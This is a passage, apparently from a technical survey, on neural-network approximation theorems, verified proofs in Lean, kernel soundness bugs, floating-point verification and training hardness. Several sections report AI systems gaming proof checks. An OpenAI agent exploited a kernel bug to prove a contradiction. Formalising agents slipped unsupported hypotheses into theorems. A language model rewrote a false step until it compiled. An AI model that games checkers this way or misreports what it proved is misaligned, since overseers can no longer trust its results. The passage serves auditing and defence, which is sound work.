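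The first two terms describe the prism, the third describes the cut, and the last describes the pyramid. For the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 0, the right-hand side is 3 + 1 + 3 − 4 = 3, which is correct. Every term needs at most two hidden layers, because max(a, b, c) equals max(a, b + relu(c − b)).

With more inputs, the proof combines n!·2^(n−2) pyramids, adding some and subtracting others. Their overlaps cancel, leaving only a multiple of the simplex and some lower-dimensional pieces. Those pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the proof has already handled.

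Brunck and colleagues also provide a Lean proof, largely written by Claude, that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a related construction with its own Lean proof, which includes explicit widths. Both formal theorems concern the maximum. Extending this result to all piecewise linear functions depends on Wang and Sun's theorem, which neither paper lists among its formalised results.

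### The price of using only two layers

For ten numbers, the tournament uses 31 units in four hidden layers, while Zimmermann's formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. For six numbers, the formula gives 22 and 315,872 units, but Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, reports an explicit network with 17 and 41 units. Nobody knows whether the size can stay polynomial as n grows. According to Myrisiotis, no known general construction achieves this.

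Known lower bounds on width leave much room for improvement. Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n inputs, however large its weights are. The proof first removes the biases, which at most doubles the width, and ensures that every first-layer unit has nonzero weights on at least two inputs. We then mark one such pair of inputs for each unit. If there are fewer than about n²/4 marks, then by a classical theorem about graphs, there are three inputs with no marked pair among them. Every unit therefore has a nonzero weight on some input outside these three. Setting the other inputs to suitable, very negative values fixes which first-layer units are on, so the first layer only forms weighted sums. The second hidden layer would then have to compute the maximum of three numbers by itself, which is impossible for a single hidden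 layer.

For 400 numbers, this means a width of at least 19,899, while the tournament's widest layer has 600 units. If a small average error is acceptable, two hidden layers of width about n² are enough, according to an earlier result of Safran and colleagues, although the weights grow as the error shrinks.

Whether two hidden layers are enough also depends on the weights. The construction of Brunck and colleagues divides by n!, and some division of this kind is unavoidable. Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues had proved that if no weight has a denominator divisible by 3, a network needs at least log₃ n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Ordinary floating-point numbers are whole numbers multiplied or divided by powers of 2, so their denominators are never divisible by 3. A network with such weights therefore cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly with two hidden layers,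 even if it does all its arithmetic without rounding.

### Why the two results agree

The Gaussian lower bound applies to networks with one hidden layer, while the exact representation theorem needs two. The efficient network for the sine also has two, so the theorems concern different kinds of shallow networks.

The universal approximation theorem is also consistent with the lower bound, because it puts no limit on the width or the weights. Bortolotto and colleagues show how wide the network must be when the weights are limited.

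Depth beyond two hidden layers still saves units, as a zigzag like Telgarsky's shows. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 1/2) rises to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it 40 times in a row takes 40 hidden layers and 80 units, and the resulting function's graph has 2⁴⁰ straight pieces, about 1.1 trillion. By Brunck and colleagues' theorem, a network with two hidden layers can reproduce the resulting function exactly. But with one input, two hidden layers of m₁ and m₂ units give at most (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1) pieces, so at least one layer must have about a million units.

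## What must be trusted in a machine-checked proof?

Once Isabelle or Lean has accepted a proof, a reader no longer has to go through its steps. For Isabelle, Bentkamp and colleagues list what the reader still has to trust: the kernel, the axioms, the formulation of the main theorems, the compiler and runtime system of Standard ML (the kernel's programming language), the operating system and the hardware. The list for Lean is the same except for the compiler. The formulation of the theorems carries the largest risk, because a second checker on a second computer would also accept a proof of a wrongly formulated theorem.

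### The axioms

Every proof assistant starts from a few axioms, which are accepted without proof. If a user adds an axiom that contradicts the others, any statement can be proved, even a false one. Bentkamp and colleagues therefore advise users to introduce new objects through Isabelle's definition mechanisms, which add no axioms. Their proof uses only the standard axioms of higher-order logic.

Lean keeps track of the axioms behind each theorem, and a single command lists them. Bortolotto and colleagues run an automatic audit on their depth-separation proof that allows only three:

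- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Classical.choice: if a type has at least one element, we may pick one, even without a method for finding it.
- Quot.sound: if we group objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group.

Most of Mathlib depends on the same three axioms. The audit also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because the placeholder that lets a user skip a proof appears in the list as an extra axiom.

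Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the axiom list is worth reading. The security company got Lean to accept a very short fake proof of the theorem using native_decide, a command that compiles a calculation, runs it and takes the result as true. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the compiler must be trusted too. The list for this proof included a fourth axiom, created by native_decide, and Bortolotto and colleagues' audit would have rejected it.

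### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel can have a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

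The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, a repository appeared with a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, leads to 1 from any positive integer. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the proof, according to a security notice on Openwall (2026). Ramana Kumar had discovered that the kernel skipped a check on certain types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the fix of 28 July and warns that the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

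Nanoda makes the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug of its own, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part was ported from the kernel's code, according to a longer extract on skybrian-links. A second checker therefore adds protection only in the parts that were written independently.

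Lean 4.34.0 later fixed three other soundness bugs, which OpenAI had found with AI systems and reported, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). After the Collatz episode, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said, "This is going to keep happening." Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

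Lean's developers are responding with more checkers and more tests. They maintain a public collection of test proofs, including *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a false proof that every checker must reject. One checker written from scratch, kiota, checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro uses Lean to prove that a checker for Lean is correct, and this work has already exposed one soundness bug.

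Kernel bugs are a small risk for theorems about neural networks. The Collatz proof was a deliberate attack, and an ordinary mistake is very unlikely to produce anything like it. The main theorems also have proofs on paper. The risk is greater when an AI system is rewarded for every proof that Lean accepts and no person reads the proof it writes. Rechecking the proof with a current kernel and a second checker is a simple precaution.

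The software around the kernel can also fail. Many automatic provers communicate with Lean through a program called the Lean REPL. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that older versions of the REPL did not pass every step to the kernel, so they accepted some incorrect proofs. NanoProof therefore rechecks every finished proof with Lean itself.

### Which definitions matter

In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 175,187 machine-written files. A critic, Nielsen, found that the proof relies on a geometric condition defined as "True", which everything satisfies, and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller (2026) compiled the archive, which took 52 hours, and confirmed in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that the proof uses this condition.

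Nielsen's conclusion does not follow, because the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones, and a step that contributes nothing cannot invalidate the others. The final statement is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and it depends on the three standard axioms. Schiller also wrote the statement out in full, without using its name, and Lean accepted Alpöge's theorem as a proof of it.

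To know what a theorem means, we need to read only the definitions that its statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The statement of the formal lower bound for the sine function does not use Hermite polynomials, and that of the Isabelle theorem about circuits does not use tensors, so a wrong definition of either could not have changed what the theorems mean. A trivial definition of "ReLU network" could change what the sine theorem means, because that theorem states that such a network exists.

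### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. Other contradictions are harder to see. Suppose a theorem begins "let σ be a sigmoidal polynomial". A sigmoidal function tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞, but a polynomial with finite limits at both ends is constant, so no such σ exists. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a single unit with activation σ computes every continuous function.

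A definition of "network" that is too broad can make the universal approximation theorem trivial. If every unit may have its own activation function, then one unit with activation f exactly computes any function f of one input. But the same freedom strengthens a lower bound, such as the one Bortolotto and colleagues proved for ridge functions of any shape. A lower bound becomes too easy to prove when the definition is too narrow, as in the Isabelle theorem that compares deep circuits only with shallow circuits that share their weights.

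The order of the quantifiers matters just as much. In the universal approximation theorem, one choice of weights has to work for every x in the region. Suppose we swap the order:

for every x in the region there exist weights θ such that |N(θ, x) − f(x)| < ε.

If the quantifiers are swapped so that the weights may depend on x, a network with the constant output f(x) is enough, and the theorem is trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example, based on the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty closed bounded set has a maximum. In the correct version, some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. With the quantifiers swapped, each y may have its own x, so taking x = y proves the statement.

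The same paper also considers a version that omits "non-empty". That version is false because the empty set contains no x, so no sound kernel would accept a proof of it. A finished proof therefore rules out statements too strong to be true, leaving only mistakes that make a theorem weaker than its readers think.

A theorem can mislead readers by taking a hard step as a hypothesis. Suppose a theorem assumes that units with activation σ can approximate every continuous function of one number, and concludes that they can approximate every continuous function of many. The theorem is correct and useful, but if its title is "universal approximation for σ", readers will think that the one-input case has been proved as well. An axiom audit does not reveal this, because hypotheses are part of the theorem's statement and do not appear in the list of axioms.

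### Showing that the hypotheses can be met

An example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other. In Isabelle, a user can collect assumptions in a package called a locale, and Bentkamp and colleagues recommend proving at least one "interpretation" of each. They illustrate this with a locale that assumes two sets of numbers A and B, with B contained in A. Taking both sets to be empty shows that the assumption is consistent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also describes automatic tests, including one that tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other and another that searches small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample to the theorem.

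*An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an empty theorem can get into a library. A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, and training tries to reduce a number called the loss. Among other results, the paper formalises a law for the variance of the loss over random settings. If this variance shrinks exponentially as circuits grow, almost all settings give nearly the same loss, which gives training little information about how to adjust them.

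The law assumes that a certain space of matrices has one dimension. Jing and colleagues proved in Lean that the space has two dimensions for one small circuit family. A later review found a theorem in their library that assumed one dimension for every size, including the size of that family. The theorem's hypotheses could therefore never hold, so they removed it. They also repaired another set of assumptions that provably could not hold for the circuits it was meant to describe.

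An example of this kind proves only that the hypotheses are consistent. Jing and colleagues say that the example for their main package of assumptions has no physical content. For some circuit families, they evaluate the law at matrices whose diagonal entries add up to 0. They avoid calling these matrices states because the diagonal entries of a quantum state must add up to 1. To apply such a theorem to a particular circuit, a user still has to prove that the circuit satisfies the hypotheses.

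### Naming what is assumed

The first version of Jing and colleagues' variance law was circular because it assumed a key step of its own derivation, and Lean accepted it. They replaced that assumption with two more basic ones and derived the step from them. Every unproved fact is now a named assumption in the theorem's statement, so readers can see it and later work can prove it. They have since proved the one-dimensionality assumption for several families of circuits. For one family, they have proved all the assumptions, so the law holds there unconditionally. They automatically audit the axioms of 62 main theorems, and for 33 formal statements they wrote a note comparing the Lean version with the intended claim.

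Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, publish such a comparison as an appendix. Their paper determines, up to logarithmic factors, how fast the error of the best learning method falls with the number of examples when there are more than two labels. A note in the paper describes the main theorems as machine-checked. The appendix is more precise:

| Part of the paper | What Lean has checked |
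|---|---|
| Upper bound on the error | The argument, with results from earlier papers as hypotheses; not the final calculation of the published rate |
| Lower bound on the error | The whole argument, given a certain combinatorial structure on D points; Lean has proved that the structure exists for D = 2 |
| Extension to learners that give several answers | Nothing, because it was written after the formalisation |

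The comparison also showed a difference in the other direction. The formal lower bound applies to the best error any classifier can achieve, while the prose version covers only classifiers in a given class.

Language models writing proofs can easily get around a difficult step by assuming it. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, call this "hypothesis laundering" when the extra assumption goes into the theorem and "definition drift" when it goes into a definition. It happened in their own project, where AI agents formalised part of a statistics textbook by Aad van der Vaart. While working on a theorem about the best possible accuracy of estimators, the agents added several assumptions that the book does not make. The code still compiled, and further work built on it.

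An auditing agent caught the problem. It had to match every hypothesis to a passage in the book or a technical requirement of Lean, and flag the rest. Wei and colleagues then removed the unsupported assumptions, but kept two hypotheses that are missing from the book's statement of the theorem, because van der Vaart introduces them in the first lines of the proof. The formal theorem is therefore narrower than the printed one, but it covers exactly the case the book proves.

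There are some assumptions that no proof assistant can check. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, used Lean to check the algebra in a model of AI coding agents, and the check refuted one of their conjectures. They point out that Lean cannot check whether the model describes real agents.

### How often automatic formalisation gets statements wrong

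Language models now translate many statements into Lean and also prove them. A statement that compiles is grammatically correct, but it may not mean what its source means. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compared the share of statements that compiled with the share that an automatic judge found faithful, and the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points across eight systems. The largest gap was for the paper's own agent, whose statements compiled in 87.2% of cases but were judged faithful in only 57.7%. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the 29.5 points to translation errors, and most of the rest to faithful statements that the judge had wrongly rejected.

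Newer models seem to translate much better. For two models released after the judge, a review classified only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. These rates also come from collections of separate statements. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier studies of faithfulness used easier mathematics and did not test definitions, on which a theorem about networks depends heavily.

False claims are especially easy to mistranslate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate steps of students' proofs into Lean, then checks them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In one typical case, a student had left out a transpose and multiplied matrices whose sizes did not match. The statement did not compile in Lean, so the language model kept revising it until it did, which corrected the student's error. In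 research, the same process could turn a false theorem into a similar true one, and the author would believe that the original had been verified.

Collections prepared by experts contain errors too. For *ReForm* (2025), annotators with experience in Lean found mistranslated statements in miniF2F and ProofNet, two standard sets of test problems. *Fyan* (2026) explains that such errors last because once a reviewer misses a bad statement, other proofs build on it and nobody checks it again. Wrongly rejecting a good statement only leads to one more round of translation.

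### Review by the authors

Only a theorem's authors know what they meant by it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) is a system that stops for their input whenever a sentence has more than one reasonable reading. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of the seven results were false as printed and needed repair, and in another, 15 of the 29 results needed some revision. For the first of these papers, the system also had to settle 94 points that the text had left open. Much of the value of formalisation thus came from corrections to the prose, which the authors had to approve.

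Bortolotto and colleagues, who used language models to help with their Lean proofs, audited the formal statements themselves and printed the main ones in the paper. The statement of the lower bound for the sine function is only a few lines long, and its conclusion is that the number of ridge functions, r, is at least c·2^(d/4)/(4M).

A reader cannot judge even this short statement on its own. The printed Lean theorem refers to c by name but does not include the condition c > 0. The paper's text gives that condition, but a reader has to find its proof elsewhere in the code. If c were 0, the conclusion would be only that r is at least 0. The upper bound is a claim that a suitable network with two hidden layers exists, and its meaning depends on the Lean definitions of such a network, its output and its weight limit. A reader has to look those up too, because the paper does not print them.

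## Do the theorems hold for floating-point arithmetic?

The approximation theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so none of these theorems applies directly to a running network. Rounding often adds only a small error, which Lean can help to bound. But rounding can also break a construction that works in exact arithmetic, and it lets some networks compute functions that they otherwise could not.

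### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form ±s × 2ᵉ, where s has a fixed number of binary digits and the whole number e has a limited range. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size:

| Format | Gap between 1/2 and 1 | Gap just below 65,536 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 0.00049 | 32 | 65,504 |
| Float32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0039 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
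| Float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A result beyond the largest floating-point number overflows and becomes infinity. A later step such as infinity minus infinity then gives NaN ("not a number").

Rounding also makes sums depend on the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Float32 has no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the result is 0. In Float64, or in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1.

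### The sigmoid network in 16 bits

In Bryant and colleagues' worked example, neighbouring sigmoid units are about 0.000144 apart and have the same slope, 61,237. Float32 has ample precision for this, since the units are about 2,400 times further apart than adjacent Float32 numbers just below 1.

In Float16, the gap between adjacent numbers from 1/2 to 1 is more than three times the distance between the centres of neighbouring units. About 3,460 units have their centres in this range, but Float16 has only about 1,000 numbers there, so groups of three or four neighbouring units are rounded to the same centre. The biases have the same problem, because those of neighbouring units differ by 8.8, while Float16 numbers of that size are 16 or 32 apart.

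The collapse alone would not push the error above the tolerance of 0.01. Units with the same centre act as one unit with a larger output weight, which leaves a coarser staircase with an error of roughly 0.003.

The sum in the output layer does more damage. Suppose that every hidden unit is exact and a program adds their contributions from left to right in Float16. Between x = 0.682 and x = 0.706, the output weights lie between 0.00073 and 0.00092. The running total is above 1/2 there, so it can move only in steps of 0.00049, and each addition rounds to two steps, or 0.00098. Over 166 units the total rises by 0.162, while the target function rises by only 0.139. If the error were at most 0.01 at both ends, the two rises could differ by at most 0.02. The network therefore misses its tolerance at one end or the other. (If the running total were still below 1/2 at x = 0.682, where the target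 is 0.511, the error would already be too large.)

Lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.009 also causes overflow, because the recipe then gives a slope of about 68,800, which is too large for Float16.

These failures concern one construction and one way of running it. Adding the terms in Float32 and rounding only the final total would avoid the bad sum. Other Float16 networks can also represent the same target as accurately as the format allows.

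### An error budget in Lean

TorchLean has a theorem that separates the sources of error for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. George and colleagues compare the target f with three versions of the network: one with its ideal real weights, one with the weights rounded to Float32 but exact arithmetic, and the one that actually runs in Float32. The theorem states that

total error ≤ approximation error + weight-rounding error + execution error,

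provided that no step produces infinity or NaN. Rounding the input to Float32 can add a further term.

The proof only has to add up three distances. The same argument works for the sigmoid example, where the approximation error is below 0.01. Rounding the weights to Float32 changes the output by less than a millionth. The execution error comes mostly from 6,925 additions, each off by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ because the running total stays below 1. Together they contribute at most about 0.0002. (This calculation is not in Lean.)

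Lean has checked the proof that the three bounds add up, but the theorem assumes the bounds. The first follows from the universal approximation theorem. The user has to prove the other two, and that no overflow occurs, for their own network.

We cannot conclude that for every ε some Float32 network stays within ε of the target. Reducing the approximation error usually takes more units, which means more rounding. The claim is false for very small ε. For example, if the target is the constant 1/3, every Float32 output is wrong by at least 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, because Float32 cannot represent 1/3 exactly.

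Proving a bound on the execution error in Lean requires a definition of Float32 arithmetic that Lean's kernel can reason about. The kernel cannot reason about Lean's built-in floating-point operations, because external code runs them. George and colleagues therefore wrote their own bit-level model of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. They proved that addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, minima and maxima in this model give the exact result rounded to Float32, as long as the result is finite. They also proved that this carries over to any expression built from these operations.

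We can then bound the error of a whole network one operation at a time. Each operation passes on the errors of its inputs, possibly enlarged, and adds its own rounding error. TorchLean now automates much of this work with a library called FloatLib. George and colleagues describe a procedure that takes the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. They also give a bound for a transformer block, a standard component of language models. This bound assumes limits on the weights and on the exact intermediate values.

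Applying the theorems to a real processor requires assuming that it matches the Lean model. The two can differ because compilers may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding, replace very small numbers with zero, or change the order of a sum. George and colleagues make the match an explicit hypothesis of any theorem about a real machine, and leave proving it for particular machines to future work. The proofs also don't cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

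Sigmoid networks have an extra difficulty because IEEE 754 does not prescribe the results of the exponential function. Two machines that both follow the standard can therefore give different values for the same sigmoid at the same input. ReLU avoids this problem because it needs only a comparison with zero, which involves no rounding.

### Networks whose output ranges are easy to compute

A second line of research concerns bounds on a network's outputs as well as their accuracy. Interval bound propagation starts from a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every possible output. These ranges are often much too wide. For the triangular bump relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2) with x between 0 and 2, the first unit ranges from 0 to 2, the second from 0 to 1, and the third is always 0. Because the method ignores that all three depend on the same x, it combines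 their extremes and gives an output range from −2 to 2, although the true range is from 0 to 1.

Better-chosen networks avoid this problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves an interval universal approximation theorem for ReLU:

for every continuous function f on a closed bounded region and every δ > 0, there exists a network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, the computed output range has its ends within δ of the smallest and largest values of f on the box.

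A box consists of one interval for each input. A single point is a box, so the ordinary universal approximation theorem is a special case.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use. The activation function must be increasing with a limit on each side, or a network must be able to build such a function from it. ReLU qualifies because relu(1 − relu(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. With a steep enough slope, such a function is almost a step, and steps can mark out the cells of a grid.

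The construction is exponentially large, and Wang and colleagues proved that no efficient method can exist in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A network of near-steps can encode a logical formula, with an output close to 1 when the formula is true and close to 0 when it is false. Finding the range of its outputs therefore solves the famously hard problem of deciding whether any input makes the formula true. If there were an efficient way to turn any network into one with accurate interval bounds, a single pass of interval arithmetic would give that range, and the problem could be solved efficiently.

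### Limits of interval analysis

A network's depth also affects what interval analysis can prove about it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, placed points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and asked for a network whose output alternates between −1 and 1 at these points and keeps its sign within a distance α of each. ReLU networks with one hidden layer can do this for any number of points. But once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine when α = 1/2), interval analysis cannot prove that a network with one hidden layer has this property, whichever such network is chosen.

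The reason is that a ReLU unit that has switched on stays on as x moves further in the same direction, so for its output to keep changing direction, the network has to cancel the slopes of earlier units with new ones. Interval analysis adds the sizes of these slopes instead of cancelling them, so its ranges widen with each change of direction. The universal approximation theorem that George and colleagues proved in Lean provides networks with one hidden layer, so it cannot guarantee accurate interval bounds. According to Mirman and colleagues, the construction of Wang and colleagues needs only two hidden layers.

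Mirman and colleagues also found a limit that applies to ReLU networks of every shape. If three points on a line have alternating labels, and each point has an interval that touches its neighbour's, then no ReLU network allows interval analysis to prove the correct label on every smaller interval inside these three. This does not contradict interval universal approximation, because the smaller intervals may come arbitrarily close to the places where the label changes. The target's value is close to zero there, so any fixed error δ is too large for intervals close enough to those places.

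They suggest that such limits help explain why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the best accuracy with a proof of robustness was about 60% at the time, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. The result for three points is weak evidence for this explanation because it depends on intervals next to the boundary. If the classes are clearly separated, suitable networks exist, although they may be enormous or hard to find.

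### The floating-point version

The proofs over the real numbers do not apply unchanged to floating-point arithmetic. The proof for ReLU, for example, computes the smaller of two numbers as (x + y − |x − y|)/2. With x = 1 and y = 2⁻³⁰, Float32 rounds both x + y and x − y to 1, so the formula gives 0 instead of y. Other steps multiply by numbers so large that the result can overflow.

In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a construction that works with rounding and prove a stronger theorem than the one for real numbers. Let f be any function of d real inputs, continuous or not, and let f̂ be f with its values rounded to the chosen format. Then there is a floating-point network for which interval bound propagation gives the exact minimum and maximum of f̂ on every box in [−1, 1]ᵈ. In particular, the network computes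 f̂ without error.

Exactness is possible in floating-point arithmetic because the inputs are finite in number. Float16 has 30,721 numbers from −1 to 1, so a function of one input in that range is a table with 30,721 entries. Over the real numbers, no network can achieve exact ranges even for some simple piecewise linear functions.

The construction builds the table in stages. The first networks use rounding errors to send all numbers up to a threshold to one value and all larger numbers to another. Combining thresholds gives a network that detects whether the input lies in a given box. Adding up the detectors for all the boxes inside an arbitrary set of inputs gives a detector for that set. The last stage stacks these sets like a staircase, with one step for each possible output value.

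The interval bounds depend on using every box inside a set. If two detectors covered the two halves of an interval, interval analysis would give each of them a range from 0 to 1 on the whole interval, so its lower bound on their sum would be 0. A detector for the whole interval prevents this. Using every box makes the network huge, because a single set can contain about 472 million intervals for one Float16 input.

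The activation function has to meet three conditions:

- It is exactly 0 at one input and has a moderate value, neither tiny nor much above 1, at another. Between these inputs its values stay between the two.
- At some threshold it strictly rises or falls from one floating-point number to the next. All its values to the left are on one side of this jump, and all its values to the right are on the other.
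- It does not change too steeply on either side of the threshold.

Hwang and colleagues show that ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and five other common functions meet the conditions if the computer always returns the floating-point number nearest to the true value. Many software libraries do not guarantee this for the sigmoid, so one would have to check the conditions for the actual code.

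The proof is on paper, and no proof assistant has checked it. An accompanying Python program carries out the construction. George and colleagues specified the property of exact ranges in TorchLean, but they do not claim to have proved that networks with this property exist.

Even the identity function, σ(x) = x, meets the three conditions, although in exact arithmetic its networks compute only weighted sums plus a constant. In Float32, however, two additions can produce a step, because (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0 for every x from 0 to 1 and 2 for every x between 1 and 3.

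As this example shows, rounding can let a network do things that it could not do in real arithmetic, so theorems about what networks cannot do may not hold in floating point. The lower bound of Bortolotto and colleagues carries over to Float32 if the rounding error is small, because a Float32 network that approximated their sine function well would then do so almost as well in real arithmetic, where the theorem applies. This argument requires a bound on the rounding error.

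### The order of addition on real machines

The theorem of Hwang and colleagues assumes that the network adds numbers from left to right. Real software often uses another order, which can depend on the processor, the library and the number of inputs in a batch. On some systems, the order changes from one run to the next.

This matters for verification programs because most of them prove statements about a network that computes in exact arithmetic. In 2020 Jia and Rinard showed that numerical error can invalidate robustness claims proved over the real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity later proved, more generally, that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output without correctly bounding the output of the deployed network.

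Interval bound propagation is reliable for a deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the network. If the order is unknown, it can fail even for a plain sum. In Float32, every intermediate result of 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is exact, so interval arithmetic gives a range that contains only 1. A machine that adds the same numbers in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ returns 0.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks they had designed so that the output depended on the arithmetic precision or the order of addition. Every verifier wrongly certified some of them. One of the networks correctly classified 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. An ordinary network is unlikely to change this much, but a proof about exact arithmetic cannot rule it out.

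They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order for a given sum is computationally hard. A cruder bound requires no search. In any order, the rounding error of a sum of n Float32 numbers is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, as long as nothing overflows. For the output layer of the sigmoid example, this is about 0.002, ten times the bound for adding from left to right but still well below the tolerance. In fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of one small unit, the order does not matter, because additions are exact unless they overflow.

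## Will training find the network that the theorem promises?

Bryant and colleagues' theorem on sigmoid networks shows only that suitable weights exist. They remark after the theorem that it shows the target f can be "learned" by a network with one hidden layer, but learning also requires a procedure that finds those weights from the information available, and the theorem does not provide one.

The weights in the sigmoid construction come directly from f, so anyone who can evaluate f anywhere and knows how fast it changes can write down the network without training. A training program has only a fixed sample of inputs with their correct outputs. If f has one input variable, a large sample may come close to every grid point, but with ten variables the grid from the earlier example has 10²⁰ cells, and any realistic sample misses almost all of them.

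### How gradient descent can stall

Most training programs use some form of gradient descent. They measure the network's error on the sample by a number called the loss, and repeatedly replace the weights θ by

θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient (the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights) and η a small positive number, the learning rate. Each step depends only on how the loss changes close to the current weights.

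Suppose the target is the earlier triangular bump between 0 and 2, and all samples lie in that interval. Training starts with three ReLU units whose input weights are 1 and whose biases are −3, −4 and −5. All three units output 0 at every sample, and they still do after any small change in the weights. The gradient is therefore zero and gradient descent never changes the weights, even though three units with other weights and biases can fit the samples perfectly. Random starting weights make such a start unlikely in a wide network.

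The sigmoid network from the worked example has a similar problem near its solution. Its units have a slope of 61,237, so if the nearest sample is 0.0005 from a unit's centre, the derivative of the unit's output with respect to its bias is below 10⁻¹³. The samples then give almost no indication of which way to move the step.

The output weights are much easier to find than the hidden weights. If we fix the hidden units, the output is linear in the output weights and the squared error is a convex function of them, so gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the smallest error possible with those units.

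### Worst-case hardness

Finding weights is also hard for other search methods, even when the network is tiny. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proves that, for a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit, deciding whether any weights fit a given list of examples is NP-complete. An efficient method that works for every list would therefore give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP, including many for which none is known.

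*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that training a single ReLU is NP-hard. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of deciding whether k of the given sets together contain every element. Each set gets a weight, and each element gets a sample with label 0. Fitting that label requires the unit's weighted sum to be zero or negative, which puts an inequality on the weights of the sets that contain the element.

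Training a single ReLU unit is easy if some choice of weights and bias fits every sample exactly. Each positive label y then gives the equation w·x + b = y, each label of 0 gives the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0, and linear programming solves such systems efficiently. The problem is hard only when no exact fit exists and we want the best approximate fit.

According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), Froese and Hertrich showed that training remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The paper itself proves that choosing an architecture can also be hard, since finding the smallest suitable network with two hidden layers is NP-hard.

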